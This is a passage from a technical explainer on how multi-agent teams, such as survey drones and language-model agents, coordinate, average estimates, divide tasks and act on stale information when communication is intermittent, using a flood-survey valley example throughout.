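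In the valley, either side can safely conclude that some agent has surveyed cell 12, but not that no agent has. Either side can also safely conclude that every cell on the operator's list has a survey, if the list is fixed and agents never withdraw surveys. The theorem concerns only consistency, so if agent 7 falsely reports a survey, all copies will contain the same false report.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes and derives the CAP theorem as a special case. Agents need to coordinate when they could make irrevocable choices that conflict with each other's. If only one agent may make a given choice, it can do so during a partition without consulting anyone. The team could therefore make agent 2 the owner of the charging pad before take-off. If the group then split, agent 2 could safely grant reservations to agents on its side,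 but the other side would have to do without the pad until contact returned.

### Rules that survive a merge

Many decisions have to respect a rule, such as a spending limit. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call a set of operations invariant confluent if merging any two rule-obeying states that the operations can reach from a common starting state always produces a state that also obeys the rule. They proved that replicas can keep accepting operations without coordination, always obey the rule and eventually agree if and only if the operations are invariant confluent.

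Suppose a wildlife permit allows the team 14 low passes over the valley. During the split, the group of four makes eight passes and the group of three makes seven. Neither group has exceeded 14, but the merged counter correctly shows 15, so the team has broken the rule. A minimum would not have this problem, because if either group has made at least five passes, so has the team.

The team can avoid the problem by dividing the budget before the split. If each agent may make two passes, the four can make at most eight and the three at most six. But an agent that has used its share must stop, even if a teammate behind the ridge has passes to spare. Bailis and colleagues describe a similar solution for assigning identification numbers. Two replicas will clash if both assign number 5, but they can assign numbers freely if each has its own range.

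When Bailis and colleagues applied their test to a standard benchmark modeled on a wholesale supplier's database, ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination. But the test covers only the rules that a programmer has written down. If nobody has specified that the charging pad holds one drone, both reservations will pass the test.

The survey team's decisions sort as follows.

| Decision | May each side decide alone? | Reason |
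|---|---|---|
| Record a survey of a cell | Yes | Later reports only add to the set |
| Number a new hazard on the map | Yes, from each agent's own range | The numbers can't clash |
| Conclude that no agent has surveyed a cell | No | The other side may have done so |
| Make a low pass | Only within shares set before the split | Two valid totals can add up to too many |
| Use the charging pad | Only the side with the pad's owner | Two reservations can conflict |
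| Choose where the whole team goes next | Only the four | Two choices would send the team both ways |

An agent may sometimes act without the agreement these tests require. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that sells an item it no longer has, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. The survey team can similarly accept a wasted flight, but it has no comparable remedy for a collision.

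### Shared files and memory of language-model agents

In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) applied the CALM test to language-model agents. Three models each attempted ten office tasks, both with a coordinating program and with agents that saw only their own part of the work. On four tasks that divided a shared resource, such as a budget, the uncoordinated agents never produced a valid result. On four monotonic tasks, they succeeded in 90–100% of runs. Coordination used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as working without it.

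These results fit the theorem but test it only weakly, because agents that can't see each other's spending will rarely stay within a joint budget. How a designer divides the work also matters. When Ju reclassified ten tasks under different assumptions, three switched between needing coordination and not needing it.

CRDTs can merge the text of files that several agents edit at once, but the merged file can still contain conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same name. In 600 runs of Pugachev's *CodeCRDT* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs in a shared document with no merge failures. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated the rate of conflicts in meaning at roughly 5–10%, but this figure is preliminary and hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by task.

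*CodeCRDT* also shows the charging-pad problem in software. An agent claims a task by writing its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and starts work if its name is still there. If a partition lasts longer than that, an agent on each side will find its own name and start. Only one claim survives when the records merge, but by then both agents have done the work. Even without a partition, 5% of updates took 200 milliseconds or more to spread, so some checks may come too early.

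Dividing work between agents and merging it at the end can produce a worse result than giving it all to one agent. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), pairs of agents wrote a financial ledger program, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. Pairs that worked in separate folders and combined their files at the end averaged 0.456, while a single agent averaged 0.544. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one without warning. Pairs that shared a folder and could claim files before writing averaged 0.669. This comparison covers only one task and one model. Claiming a file also requires contact with the program that records claims, so a cut-off agent couldn't do it.

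Even when a group keeps every contribution, the combined text can contradict itself. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tested a program that records which version of each document an agent has read and rejects its work if any of those documents has since changed. The agent must then read the new version and try again. When several agents wrote to one shared text, this preserved all their contributions, but every final text contradicted itself. When later writes simply replaced earlier ones, 85.6% of final texts contradicted themselves, presumably because some contradictions disappeared along with the lost work. When each agent wrote its own document, the results were coherent with or without the check. Hellerstein's analysis would also support giving each document a single owner.

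Shared memory can hold the same report in different words, a difficulty that sets of cell numbers don't have. A set keeps one copy of a numbered survey report that two agents send, but if they paraphrase it, the set keeps both versions, and a reader may take them for independent evidence. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this among the failures of shared memory, in which a claim that agents repeat often enough begins to be mistaken for one supported by evidence.

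Majority rule also needs an adjustment when the agents are language models. Raft keeps agents in the same state only if they respond identically to the same log, but as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, a language model's output is a random sample. Seven agents that read the committed command "survey the most urgent cell next" might choose seven different cells. One agent should therefore choose the cell before the command is logged, so that the log records "survey cell 12 next".

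## How do agents that meet only now and then converge on one value?

The seven agents have each estimated how far the flood has risen since morning, and their answers range from 20 to 60 centimetres. A merged record would keep all seven answers, but the operator needs one figure. The agents can converge on one without a leader, a vote or any moment when all of them are in contact. Whenever agents meet, each averages its estimate with those of the others present. This method, called linear consensus, brings the estimates ever closer together but never produces a final decision. The proof by Fischer and colleagues that exact agreement can stall forever therefore doesn't rule it out.

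### Averaging with whoever is in range

At each step, agent *i* replaces its value x_i with a weighted average of its own value and those of its current neighbours:

x_i(t+1) = w_ii(t)·x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij(t)·x_j(t),

where the sum runs over the neighbours *j*, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. An agent without neighbours keeps its value. The value may be an estimate, a clock reading, a heading or a place to meet. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the idea to research on groups of experts that began in the 1960s.

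In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that moved at the same speed, each turning to the average heading of itself and the particles near it. The particles ended up moving in the same direction, even though each one's neighbours kept changing. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) explained why in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*. They call a series of communication graphs jointly connected if all their links, combined into one graph, connect the whole group. If time can be divided into consecutive windows of limited length, and the graphs in each window are jointly connected, all headings converge to a common one, even if the group is never connected at any single moment. The proof treats headings as ordinary numbers, so the average of 1° and 359° comes out as 180°. A real drone would need another way to average directions.

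Suppose the survey agents meet in pairs, and each pair takes the midpoint of its two values. Agents 4 and 5 meet across the ridge only every third round.

| Round | Meetings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 24 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 56 | 56 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 1–3, 2–4, 6–7 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 56 | 48 | 48 | 24 |
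| 3 | 4–5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 44 | 44 | 48 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 32 | 32 | 38 | 38 | 46 | 46 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 1–3, 2–4, 6–7 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 47 | 12 |
| 6 | 4–5 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 47 | 47 | 12 |

No single round connects all seven agents, but any three consecutive rounds together do. If the agents continue in this order, the spread shrinks by a quarter every three rounds and falls below one centimetre in round 32. If agents 4 and 5 never met, the group of four would stay at 32 and the group of three would settle near 50.7. The agents in each group would agree with one another but could not tell from their own values that the other group disagreed.

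### Why the spread shrinks

An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so the highest value in the group can't rise and the lowest can't fall. The spread between them therefore never grows. The spread may stay the same for a round, as in rounds 4 and 6, so a proof has to cover whole windows.

Agent 1 starts at 20, which is 40 below the highest value, 60. When it meets another agent, both move to the average of their two values. The other agent's value is at most 60, so both end up at least half as far below 60 as agent 1 was before the meeting. In every three-round window, at least one agent that agent 1's value hasn't yet influenced meets one that it has. After six windows, or 18 rounds, agent 1's value has influenced all seven agents, so all of them are below 60 and the highest value must have dropped.

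This argument guarantees only that the spread shrinks by at least one part in 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) every 18 rounds. But the guaranteed fraction is the same each time, so the spread tends to zero. Moreau (2008), in *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*, uses a similar argument for agents that adjust their values continuously, and calls the resulting estimates conservative.

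### One-way links and growing gaps

Radio links don't always work in both directions, and in 2005 Moreau proved a convergence theorem that covers one-way links. Lorenz (2011) explains in *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* that the theorem requires at least one agent's value to be able to reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, within every time window of some fixed length. A stricter condition requires enough contact between every pair of agents in each window. *Consensus in Multiagent Systems under communication failure* (2024) treats this as a special case of Moreau's condition.

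The fixed length matters because, without it, agents can keep influencing one another forever and still not converge. In a counterexample of Moreau's that Lorenz describes, three agents start at 0, 1 and 1. The second agent listens to the first until their values are close, before the two exchange values, so the first agent barely moves. The second agent then does the same with the third. Each cycle includes more listening than the one before, so the first and third agents move less and less, and the gap between them levels off at about a third of its original size.

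Lorenz proved that the windows may grow without limit if they grow slowly enough, roughly with the logarithm of the number of windows so far. Olfati-Saber and colleagues restate another of Moreau's results, which applies to two-way links and needs no limit on the windows, as long as links that connect the group keep recurring. A long partition in the valley would then delay agreement but not prevent it.

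### When the limit is the true average

In the table, the seven values add up to 280 in every row. When two agents both adopt the midpoint of their values, one value rises as much as the other falls, so the average stays at 40 and the agents converge on it. The operator wants this average if all seven estimates are equally reliable.

Agents that follow the rule in Vicsek's simulation generally don't converge on the average of their starting values, because each agent gives equal weight to itself and every neighbour. Suppose agent 4 hovers above the ridge and can reach agents 3 and 5, but those two can't reach each other. Agents 3 and 5 each start at 28 and agent 4 starts at 49, so the average is 35. Agents 3 and 5 each average two values, while agent 4 averages three. Their starting values therefore count in the ratio 2:3:2, and the three agents converge on 37. When links change over time,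 the weights depend on who meets whom and in what order, so nobody can work out the limit in advance, except that it lies between the lowest and highest starting values.

The agents can avoid this bias if both ends of every link move by the same share ε of the difference between them:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + ε Σ_j [x_j(t) − x_i(t)].

In a group of seven, any share below one seventh is safe. Jadbabaie and colleagues analysed a version of this rule and point out that each agent must know an upper limit on the group's size to choose a safe share.

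A lost message can still shift the average. Suppose that in round 3 agent 4 receives agent 5's value, but agent 5 doesn't receive agent 4's. Agent 4 moves to 44 while agent 5 stays at 56. The total rises from 280 to 292, and if all later exchanges succeed, the group converges on 41.7 instead of 40. To prevent this, agents 4 and 5 would have to ensure that both change their values or neither does. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that, for the same reason the two generals can't coordinate their attack.

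### How much delay averaging can bear

Messages that arrive late can make averaging unstable. Suppose each agent adjusts its value continuously, at a rate equal to the sum of its differences from its neighbours, and that every message takes time τ to arrive. The rule becomes

dx_i/dt = Σ_j [x_j(t−τ) − x_i(t−τ)].

Each agent compares the delayed values it receives with its own value from the same time. *First and Second Order Consensus with Constant Uniform Delays* (2023) describes this as the usual approach. If the delay is too long, an agent keeps correcting a difference that has already disappeared. It overshoots, then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow.

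The longest safe delay depends on how strongly the group corrects its disagreements, which engineers calculate from the graph's Laplacian. This is a table with a row and a column for each agent, containing each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the list of the agents' values gives each agent's total difference from its neighbours. For some patterns of disagreement, this multiplication only rescales the pattern by a factor, called its eigenvalue. The group most strongly corrects the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

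Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, proved that if all links of a connected, undirected graph have the same delay, the agents converge on the average of their starting values exactly when

τ < π / (2·λ_max).

The π comes from an oscillation. A pattern of disagreement z with eigenvalue λ changes according to dz/dt = −λ·z(t−τ). When τ = π/(2λ), the delay shifts the wave z = cos(λt) by exactly a quarter of a cycle, so the wave satisfies this equation and the disagreement oscillates forever.

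Suppose all seven agents are linked to each other with weights of 1. If agent 1 is one unit above the average, agent 2 is one unit below and the rest are at the average, agent 1 differs from agent 2 by 2 and from each of the other five by 1. These differences add up to 7, which is seven times agent 1's distance from the average, so this pattern of disagreement has an eigenvalue of 7. Every other pattern of disagreement has the same eigenvalue, so λ_max = 7 and the delay must stay below π/14, or about 0.22 time units. If one time unit lasts ten seconds, the limit is about 2.2 seconds.

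Fewer links can make the group more tolerant of delay. Seven agents in a line have six links and a λ_max of about 3.8, so they can tolerate a delay of 0.41 time units. But if the six links instead join six agents to a central seventh, λ_max is 7, as in the fully linked group. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore advise against networks with hubs. The line converges more slowly than the fully linked group, because the smallest eigenvalue above zero determines how fast the most persistent disagreement fades, and it is about 0.2 for the line and 7 for the fully linked group.

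An agent can also compare its neighbours' old values with its own current one. Moreau proved that the agents then converge under any fixed delay, even if the links are one-way and change over time. *Stability of leaderless multi-agent systems. Extension of a result by Moreau* covers any delays that have an upper limit. But Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that this rule generally doesn't preserve the average. It would suit drones that only need a common heading better than drones that are pooling measurements. For agents that do need the average, *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* (Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate, 2005) gives conditions for reaching it, including when delays differ between links or vary over time.

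### When motors limit the correction

An agent can change a number in its memory by any amount, but a drone's motors limit how quickly it can match its teammates' position or speed. Suppose the distance between two drones grows by 10% per second unless they correct it, and their motors can reduce it by at most two metres per second. Once they are more than 20 metres apart, they drift further apart even with perfect communication.

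Silva and Hsieh (2023), in *Local Input-to-State Stability for Consensus in the Presence of Intermittent Communication*, studied agents whose one-way links appear and disappear at random. They calculated a set of starting states from which the average squared difference between agents is guaranteed to approach zero. Agents that start outside this set may or may not converge. In their example, communication among three agents switched at random between three graphs, one of which had no links. No single graph connected all three agents, but the graphs combined did.

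More frequent switching didn't always help. The calculated set was largest when the graphs switched at about half the original rate, and smaller at a quarter of that rate and at fifteen times that rate. For such agents, joint connectivity isn't enough to ensure agreement, so a designer also has to know how far apart they can start.

### One agent that never changes its value

Jadbabaie and colleagues also considered a group with a leader, an extra agent that keeps a fixed heading. They proved that all the other agents converge to the leader's heading if the links in each bounded time window connect them to the leader, directly or through one another. For example, a drone with an accurate clock can act as the leader by never adjusting it, so that the other drones' clocks converge to the correct time.

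The followers don't need to know which agent is the leader, so a compromised agent can take the role. Suppose agent 7 keeps its value at 0 and reports at every meeting that the water hasn't risen. The other six start with the same estimates as before, which average 40 centimetres, and all the agents meet in the same order. Agent 7 meets only agent 6, once every three rounds. After 60 rounds the highest honest estimate is about 14 centimetres, and after about 200 rounds it is about 1 centimetre. Outnumbering agent 7 doesn't help the other six, because each meeting with agent 7 lowers the sum of their estimates and no meeting raises it. Their estimates also draw closer together, as they would in a group with no compromised agent.

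If two agents hold different values and neither ever changes its own, the group never agrees. With agent 7 fixed at 0 and agent 1 at 100, the honest agents' estimates would remain scattered between the two. An agent can limit the influence of fixed values by discarding the most extreme values it receives, but agent 6 meets one neighbour at a time, so it has no other report to compare with agent 7's.

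## How do robot teams divide work when contact is intermittent?

Averaging gives every agent the same value, but the seven agents have to go to different cells to survey the valley efficiently. They also have to decide how much flying time to spend on staying in touch, because a drone that flies back over the ridge to restore contact surveys nothing new on the way. Amigoni, Banfi and Basilico sort exploring teams by the contact they require in *Multirobot Exploration of Communication-Restricted Environments*. Some teams stay connected at all times, some reconnect at particular events such as a set time or a discovery, and some exchange data only when robots happen to meet.

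### Staying connected at all times

In a team that stays connected, a robot moves only to places from which it can still communicate with every teammate, directly or through relays. Planners usually predict that two robots will have a direct link only if they are close together or in sight of each other. While these predictions hold, all the robots share one map, the operator can watch live video, and the team never splits into groups that decide separately.

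The main drawback of staying connected to the operator is limited range. Suppose each drone's radio reaches 200 metres and the operator stays at the mouth of the valley. Seven drones in a line can reach 1,400 metres and no further, and only the last can survey cells at that distance while the other six relay its signal. Amigoni and colleagues describe experiments by Torsten Andre in which a chain of robots seemed preferable only early in a mission. Later, robots that carried data back and forth did better.

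Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) argue in *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks* that constant connection is often impossible to ensure in practice because wireless channels are so uncertain.

A chain also breaks if any robot in the middle fails. A graph is *k*-connected if it stays connected after the loss of any *k* − 1 members. To stay connected after losing any two members, the seven agents need a 3-connected graph, in which each has at least three neighbours. That takes at least 11 links, compared with six in a chain.

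*Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a planner for aerial robots that track ground targets. The planner assigns moves one robot at a time, rejecting any move that would leave the team with too few independent links and picking the most useful of the rest. If no move passes, the robot stays where it is. A team that starts with enough links therefore still has enough after moving, although robots may lose contact while they move.

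One simulated team of eight could lose three robots in 56 ways. Of these, 36 would have split the survivors without the connectivity rule, and none would with it. The rule had almost no downside when radio range was long enough to link the team densely. In sparser teams, it rejected at least one move in 32% of planning steps, and the robots tracked somewhat fewer targets. At the sparsest setting, worst-case losses still split the team in 12.5% of planning cycles, compared with 24.7% for a planner that prepared for losses but ignored links. The rule's guarantee doesn't cover those cases because it assumes the team already has enough links.

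### Meeting by chance

Robots can instead work separately and merge their maps whenever they come within range. They never wait or make detours to meet, but they have no guarantee of sharing what they find, so two robots may explore the same area.

In a small space, robots may be able to coordinate through chance meetings alone. Amigoni and colleagues cite an experiment in an 18 by 14 metre area, where robots with a radio range of 30% of the area's diameter performed about as well as robots with unlimited communication. In the valley, however, agents 5, 6 and 7 could work behind the ridge all day without meeting the others.

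In another system from the survey, each robot decides for itself when to report. It compares the data it hasn't delivered with its estimate of what the base already has, and returns when the difference is large enough. If two returning robots meet, one carries both sets of data to the base and the other goes back to exploring. This saves trips, but there is still no limit on how late the data may arrive.

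### Planned meetings

Yiannis Kantaros and Michael Zavlanos developed an intermediate approach called intermittent connectivity control, in which robots separate to work but meet again in small, overlapping groups. The survey team could form the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}. Information from agent 1 would then pass to agents 3, 4 and 5 in turn and reach agent 7 at the fourth meeting.

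In an early version of the method, every robot belonged to exactly two groups, and each group had one fixed meeting place. Kantaros and colleagues let robots belong to any number of groups, choose among several meeting places and fit the meetings around their own tasks. The robots first settle the order of the meetings, then choose the places as they go to keep travel short. The method guarantees that every group keeps meeting, so all news eventually gets through. But this liveness guarantee sets no time limit, so an urgent warning, such as one about a helicopter, could arrive an hour late.

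In *Multi-Robot Data Gathering Under Buffer Constraints and Intermittent Communication*, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) limited how much data a robot may store, which made some meetings more urgent. Before its memory fills, a robot has to hand its data to a relay robot, which uploads it. A designer can set the limit below the memory's real capacity to force more frequent deliveries. The limit restricts the amount of undelivered data but not its age, so a robot that finds little may stay away for a long time.

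### One meeting, step by step

*MoRoCo* requires everything that any robot learns to reach the operator within a time *T*, which the operator sets. The robots form a ring, and each regularly meets its two neighbours, one at a time. At some of these meetings, one robot agrees to take the merged data to the operator.

Each robot carries a list with one time for each team member. If the entry for agent 6 is minute 6, everything agent 6 had learned by then either has reached the operator or is part of a delivery that a robot has committed to make. Suppose *T* is 20 minutes, and agents 2 and 3 meet at minute 14.

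1. They merge their maps and, for each member, keep the later of their two times. The earliest time in the merged list is minute 6, so the next delivery must reach the operator by minute 26.
2. They work out how soon each could reach the operator after keeping its existing appointments. If a delivery can't wait, the one that could arrive sooner agrees to make it, and the deadline for the next delivery moves back.
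3. They divide the remaining cells and choose when and where to meet again. From that meeting, either must still be able to reach the operator in time.
4. Each leaves to survey its cells and keep its appointment with its other neighbour.

The condition in step 3 is

t_meet + travel time to the operator ≤ T + χ,

where χ is the earliest time in the list. If no delivery is due yet, agents 2 and 3 could meet at minute 21 at a place four minutes from the operator, because 21 + 4 is less than 26. A place seven minutes away would be too far. They would then drop the most costly cell from their plan and try again.

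This works because the operator's oldest information ages between deliveries, so it is oldest just before the next one arrives. If the last delivery included everyone's news up to time χ and the next arrives by χ + *T*, the oldest information is never older than *T*. Each delivery must also bring newer information than the one before.

The guarantee depends on robots meeting as scheduled. If one doesn't appear, its neighbour waits for a fixed time and then removes it from the ring. In a simulation with two failures, one team needed three further meetings to complete its recovery. Information from the surviving robots still arrived within the limit, but information held only by a failed robot is lost unless another robot can retrieve it.

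### What a deadline costs

A short deadline for getting news to the operator keeps robots close. The simulated robots in *MoRoCo* moved at no more than one metre per second. With a 160-second deadline, news gathered more than 160 metres of travel from the operator could arrive in time only if radio covered part of the distance.

The operator can relax this constraint by moving forward behind the robots. In tests with four robots and one operator, the robots explored all of a building, a cave and a larger indoor area when the operator guided them. Without guidance, they explored 75.6% of the building, 80.5% of the cave and 33.2% of the indoor area. Three older methods, modified to meet the same deadline, explored less than 20% of the indoor area.

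Meetings can also be too frequent. When two small teams exploring a building had to exchange maps at least every 240 seconds, the areas they explored overlapped by 71.9%. With a limit of 300 seconds, the overlap was 40.7%. According to the study, early exchanges merged the maps before either team had finished the areas near it. But in a larger underground environment, removing the exchanges raised the overlap between two teams from 26.6% to 84.0% and the time to finish from 1,872 to 2,433 seconds.

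### When should the whole team meet?

News spreads slowly when robots meet only in pairs, so *CoCoPlan* reconnects the whole team at each meeting. The robots can stay spread out as long as communication links connect them all. They tell each other which tasks they have found, and one robot computes the next plan, including the time and place of the next meeting. It looks for the plan that completes the most tasks per minute up to that meeting. For example, it would choose six tasks with a meeting after three minutes over nine tasks with a meeting after five.

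The researchers compared this with other ways of arranging contact, using ten simulated robots in a tunnel-like environment and a cave. Some of their results were:

| When robots communicate | Tasks completed, tunnels | Contacts, tunnels | Tasks completed, cave | Contacts, cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team, at times chosen by *CoCoPlan* | 99.0 | 13.0 | 98.7 | 13.7 |
| Whole team, every 35 seconds | 96.0 | 17.7 | 83.7 | 20.7 |
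| Whole team, every 80 seconds | 87.7 | 9.0 | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| Fixed pairs | 52.3 | 7.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Whenever robots happen to meet | 30.0 | 166.3 | 57.7 | 166.7 |

Robots that met by chance had by far the most contacts but completed few tasks. Many tasks needed several robots with particular abilities, and the robots that happened to meet probably often lacked them. Fixed pairs lost time waiting. In the tunnels, they averaged 85 seconds between finishing their last task and their next contact, compared with 2.8 seconds for *CoCoPlan*.

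These averages come from three trials each, and the researchers had to adapt several rival methods to tasks they weren't designed for. They also didn't test a team that stayed connected throughout, so the results can't show whether planned meetings beat constant contact. *CoCoPlan* has a clear weakness for a team that may lose members, because every robot waits until all the others are in position. If agent 3 had got stuck on the way, the other six would wait indefinitely unless the designer added a time limit.

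### Dividing the cells by auction

Once some agents are in contact, they have to decide who surveys which cell. In a simple auction, one agent acts as auctioneer and announces a cell. The others bid, for example by reporting how far they would have to fly to reach it, and the auctioneer awards the cell to the agent with the shortest flight.

Both the bid and the award have to arrive. If each message has a 30% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the best-placed agent both wins the cell and learns that it has won only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If its bid is lost, a worse-placed agent gets the cell. If the award is lost, nobody surveys it. An auctioneer that receives no confirmation may offer the cell again, but if only the confirmation was lost, two agents will then survey it.

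### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a way to auction tasks without an auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each agent builds a list, or bundle, of tasks it would take on. It also records the highest bid it knows of for every task, which agent made that bid, and how recent its information about each teammate is.

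The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each agent adds tasks to its bundle one at a time. It bids the amount a task would add to the value of its whole route, and adds the task only if that bid beats the highest one it knows of. In the second, neighbours exchange their records. An agent that has been outbid gives up that task and every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the earlier task.

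Suppose agents 4 and 5 both want cells 12 and 15, with these values:

| | Cell 12 alone | Cell 15 alone | Cell 15 after adding cell 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Agents 4 and 5 both add cell 12 first and cell 15 second. When they compare bids, agent 5 wins cell 12 by 10 to 9, and agent 4 leads for cell 15 by 6 to 4. Agent 4 gives up cell 12, and also cell 15 because it added that cell after cell 12. It then bids 7 for cell 15 and wins. Agent 5 surveys cell 12 and agent 4 surveys cell 15.

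Information can also travel through a third agent. Agent 4 ignores an old report of agent 5's bids from agent 3 if it has heard from agent 5 more recently. Choi and colleagues proved that in a connected network the agents settle on an assignment without conflicts, provided that having other tasks never makes a task more valuable to an agent. If the agents also calculate from the same information, the assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one.

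### One lost bid

Suppose agent 5 receives agent 4's bids, but agent 5's own message is lost. Agent 5's bid of 10 for cell 12 beats agent 4's 9, so agent 5 flies there. Agent 4 has received no bid higher than its own 9, so it flies there too. Both have followed the algorithm correctly. If a later message gets through before they arrive, agent 4 will turn back, but if the ridge blocks the signal for long enough, both will survey the cell.

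During a partition, each side can still assign cells without conflicts among its own members, but both sides may assign the same cell. A cell can also go uncovered if, for example, agent 5 wins cell 12 and then crashes behind the ridge, because the others may leave the cell to it indefinitely. Agents therefore need a rule for when to stop honouring a claim.

### Which methods cope best with lost messages?

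Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, compared six auction algorithms as communication between auctioneer and bidders worsened from perfect to nonexistent. Many performed similarly when every message arrived but got worse in different ways as messages were lost, so the best auction depended on link quality. Repeating earlier awards in later rounds was an easy way to improve results. In the example with 30% loss, sending the award twice would raise the best-placed agent's chance of winning the cell and knowing it from 49% to about 64%.

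In *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*, Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020) tested five methods that work without a central auctioneer, including a version of the bundle algorithm that doesn't require agents to exchange messages in step. They ran each method with three models of communication. In the Bernoulli model, each message is lost with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened to the one before. In the Gilbert–Elliott model, the link switches between a good and a bad state, so losses come in bursts, as they would behind the ridge, and repeating a message helps less. The Rayleigh fading model represents a signal whose strength fluctuates as its reflections interfere with each other.

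As with the auctions, no single method was best at every level of communication, so designers should test methods under the message losses they expect in the field. In *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors*, Cao, Long and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to corrupted bits and delays, for tasks assigned both before and during a mission.

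### Underground in the Subterranean Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran its Subterranean Challenge from 2018 to 2021. Teams of robots had to map tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces, and locate objects such as backpacks and phones. An operator could direct them only from a base station at the entrance, and rock blocked much of the radio signal.

ACHORD, the system whose robots once retrieved data from a stuck teammate, came out of this competition. Its robots extend the network by dropping small radios as they advance. They monitor the quality of their links, send the most important data first and can return to restore contact. ACHORD maintains a network near the entrance while letting robots go beyond it, combining two policies that simulations tend to treat separately. Unlike *MoRoCo*, it doesn't guarantee how soon data will reach the base. Its developers tested it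 in several underground sites, including the course used for the final. The competition also tested walking, flying and object recognition, so a team's score is weak evidence of how well its communication policy worked.

Another planner developed for the challenge deals with robots that haven't heard about a change of plan. Klaesson, Nilsson and colleagues, in *Planning and Optimization for Multi-Robot Planetary Cave Exploration under Intermittent Connectivity Constraints*, treat the plan as data that robots have to deliver. A robot stays where it is until a teammate brings it the new plan, and the base station must not count on it to do anything new before then.

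In the valley, the operator might want agent 6 to relay data from the far side. The new plan would first send agent 4 over the ridge to tell agent 6. Agent 6 would still be waiting where it finished its last job, so agent 4 would know where to find it. The drawback is that robots sit idle after finishing their jobs until the new plan reaches them. Klaesson and colleagues reported only preliminary simulations of this method.

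### When less communication helps

More contact doesn't always help a group respond to change. In *When Less Is More*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) had swarms of simple robots try to agree on the best option in their surroundings, then changed which option was best. The robots could sense only what was near them. Swarms adapted better when the robots had a shorter communication range and therefore fewer links. The result held for several rules of behaviour in mathematical models and simulations, and in experiments with 50 small robots called Kilobots.

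The robots used variants of the voter model, in which a robot adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. When a better option appears, only the few robots near it detect it. If they can hear the whole swarm, nearly every message they receive favours the old option, and they soon return to the majority view. With a shorter communication range, they receive fewer such messages and may keep the new opinion long enough to pass it on to their neighbours.

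Suppose all seven survey agents have agreed that the south end is most urgent, and then agent 6 sees a dam failing in the north. If it could reach every teammate and copied one at random each minute, it would within a minute go back to ranking the south end first. Behind the ridge, where it can't reach them all, it might persuade agents 5 and 7 before that happens.

The advantage of a shorter range depends on how the robots treat what they hear. A robot that gave newer evidence more weight, or passed on "the dam is failing" as a new fact, would have less reason to give way to a majority with outdated information. A shorter range also wouldn't help the survey agents avoid assigning the same cell twice, because they need to know about each other's claims to do that.

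## How long can an agent safely act on old information?

Agents out of contact have to act on what their teammates last reported. How long a report stays usable depends on how quickly the facts can change and how much harm a mistake would do. For moving robots, a designer can calculate a time limit from their top speeds.

### Where a silent teammate could be

Agents 4 and 5 are 10 metres apart when they lose contact. Each can fly at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, and they must stay at least 2 metres apart. After *t* seconds of silence, agent 5 could be anywhere within 2*t* metres of its last reported position. This reachable region grows until the next message arrives.

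In the worst case the two fly straight at each other. The gap then shrinks by 4 metres per second, and they use up the 8 spare metres in 2 seconds. In general, the safe time is

t = (d − d_min) / (v₁ + v₂),

where d is the distance at last contact, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and v₁ and v₂ are the top speeds. A late message leaves less time. If agent 5's report took half a second to arrive, agent 5 may already have moved a metre, so agent 4 has only 1.75 seconds left.

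Agent 4 can gain time by controlling its own movement.

| Agent 4's movement | Time until agent 5 could come within 2 metres |
|---|---|
| Straight towards agent 5's last position | 2 seconds |
| Hovering | 4 seconds |
| At full speed, at right angles to the line between them | 12 seconds |
| Directly away at full speed | No limit |

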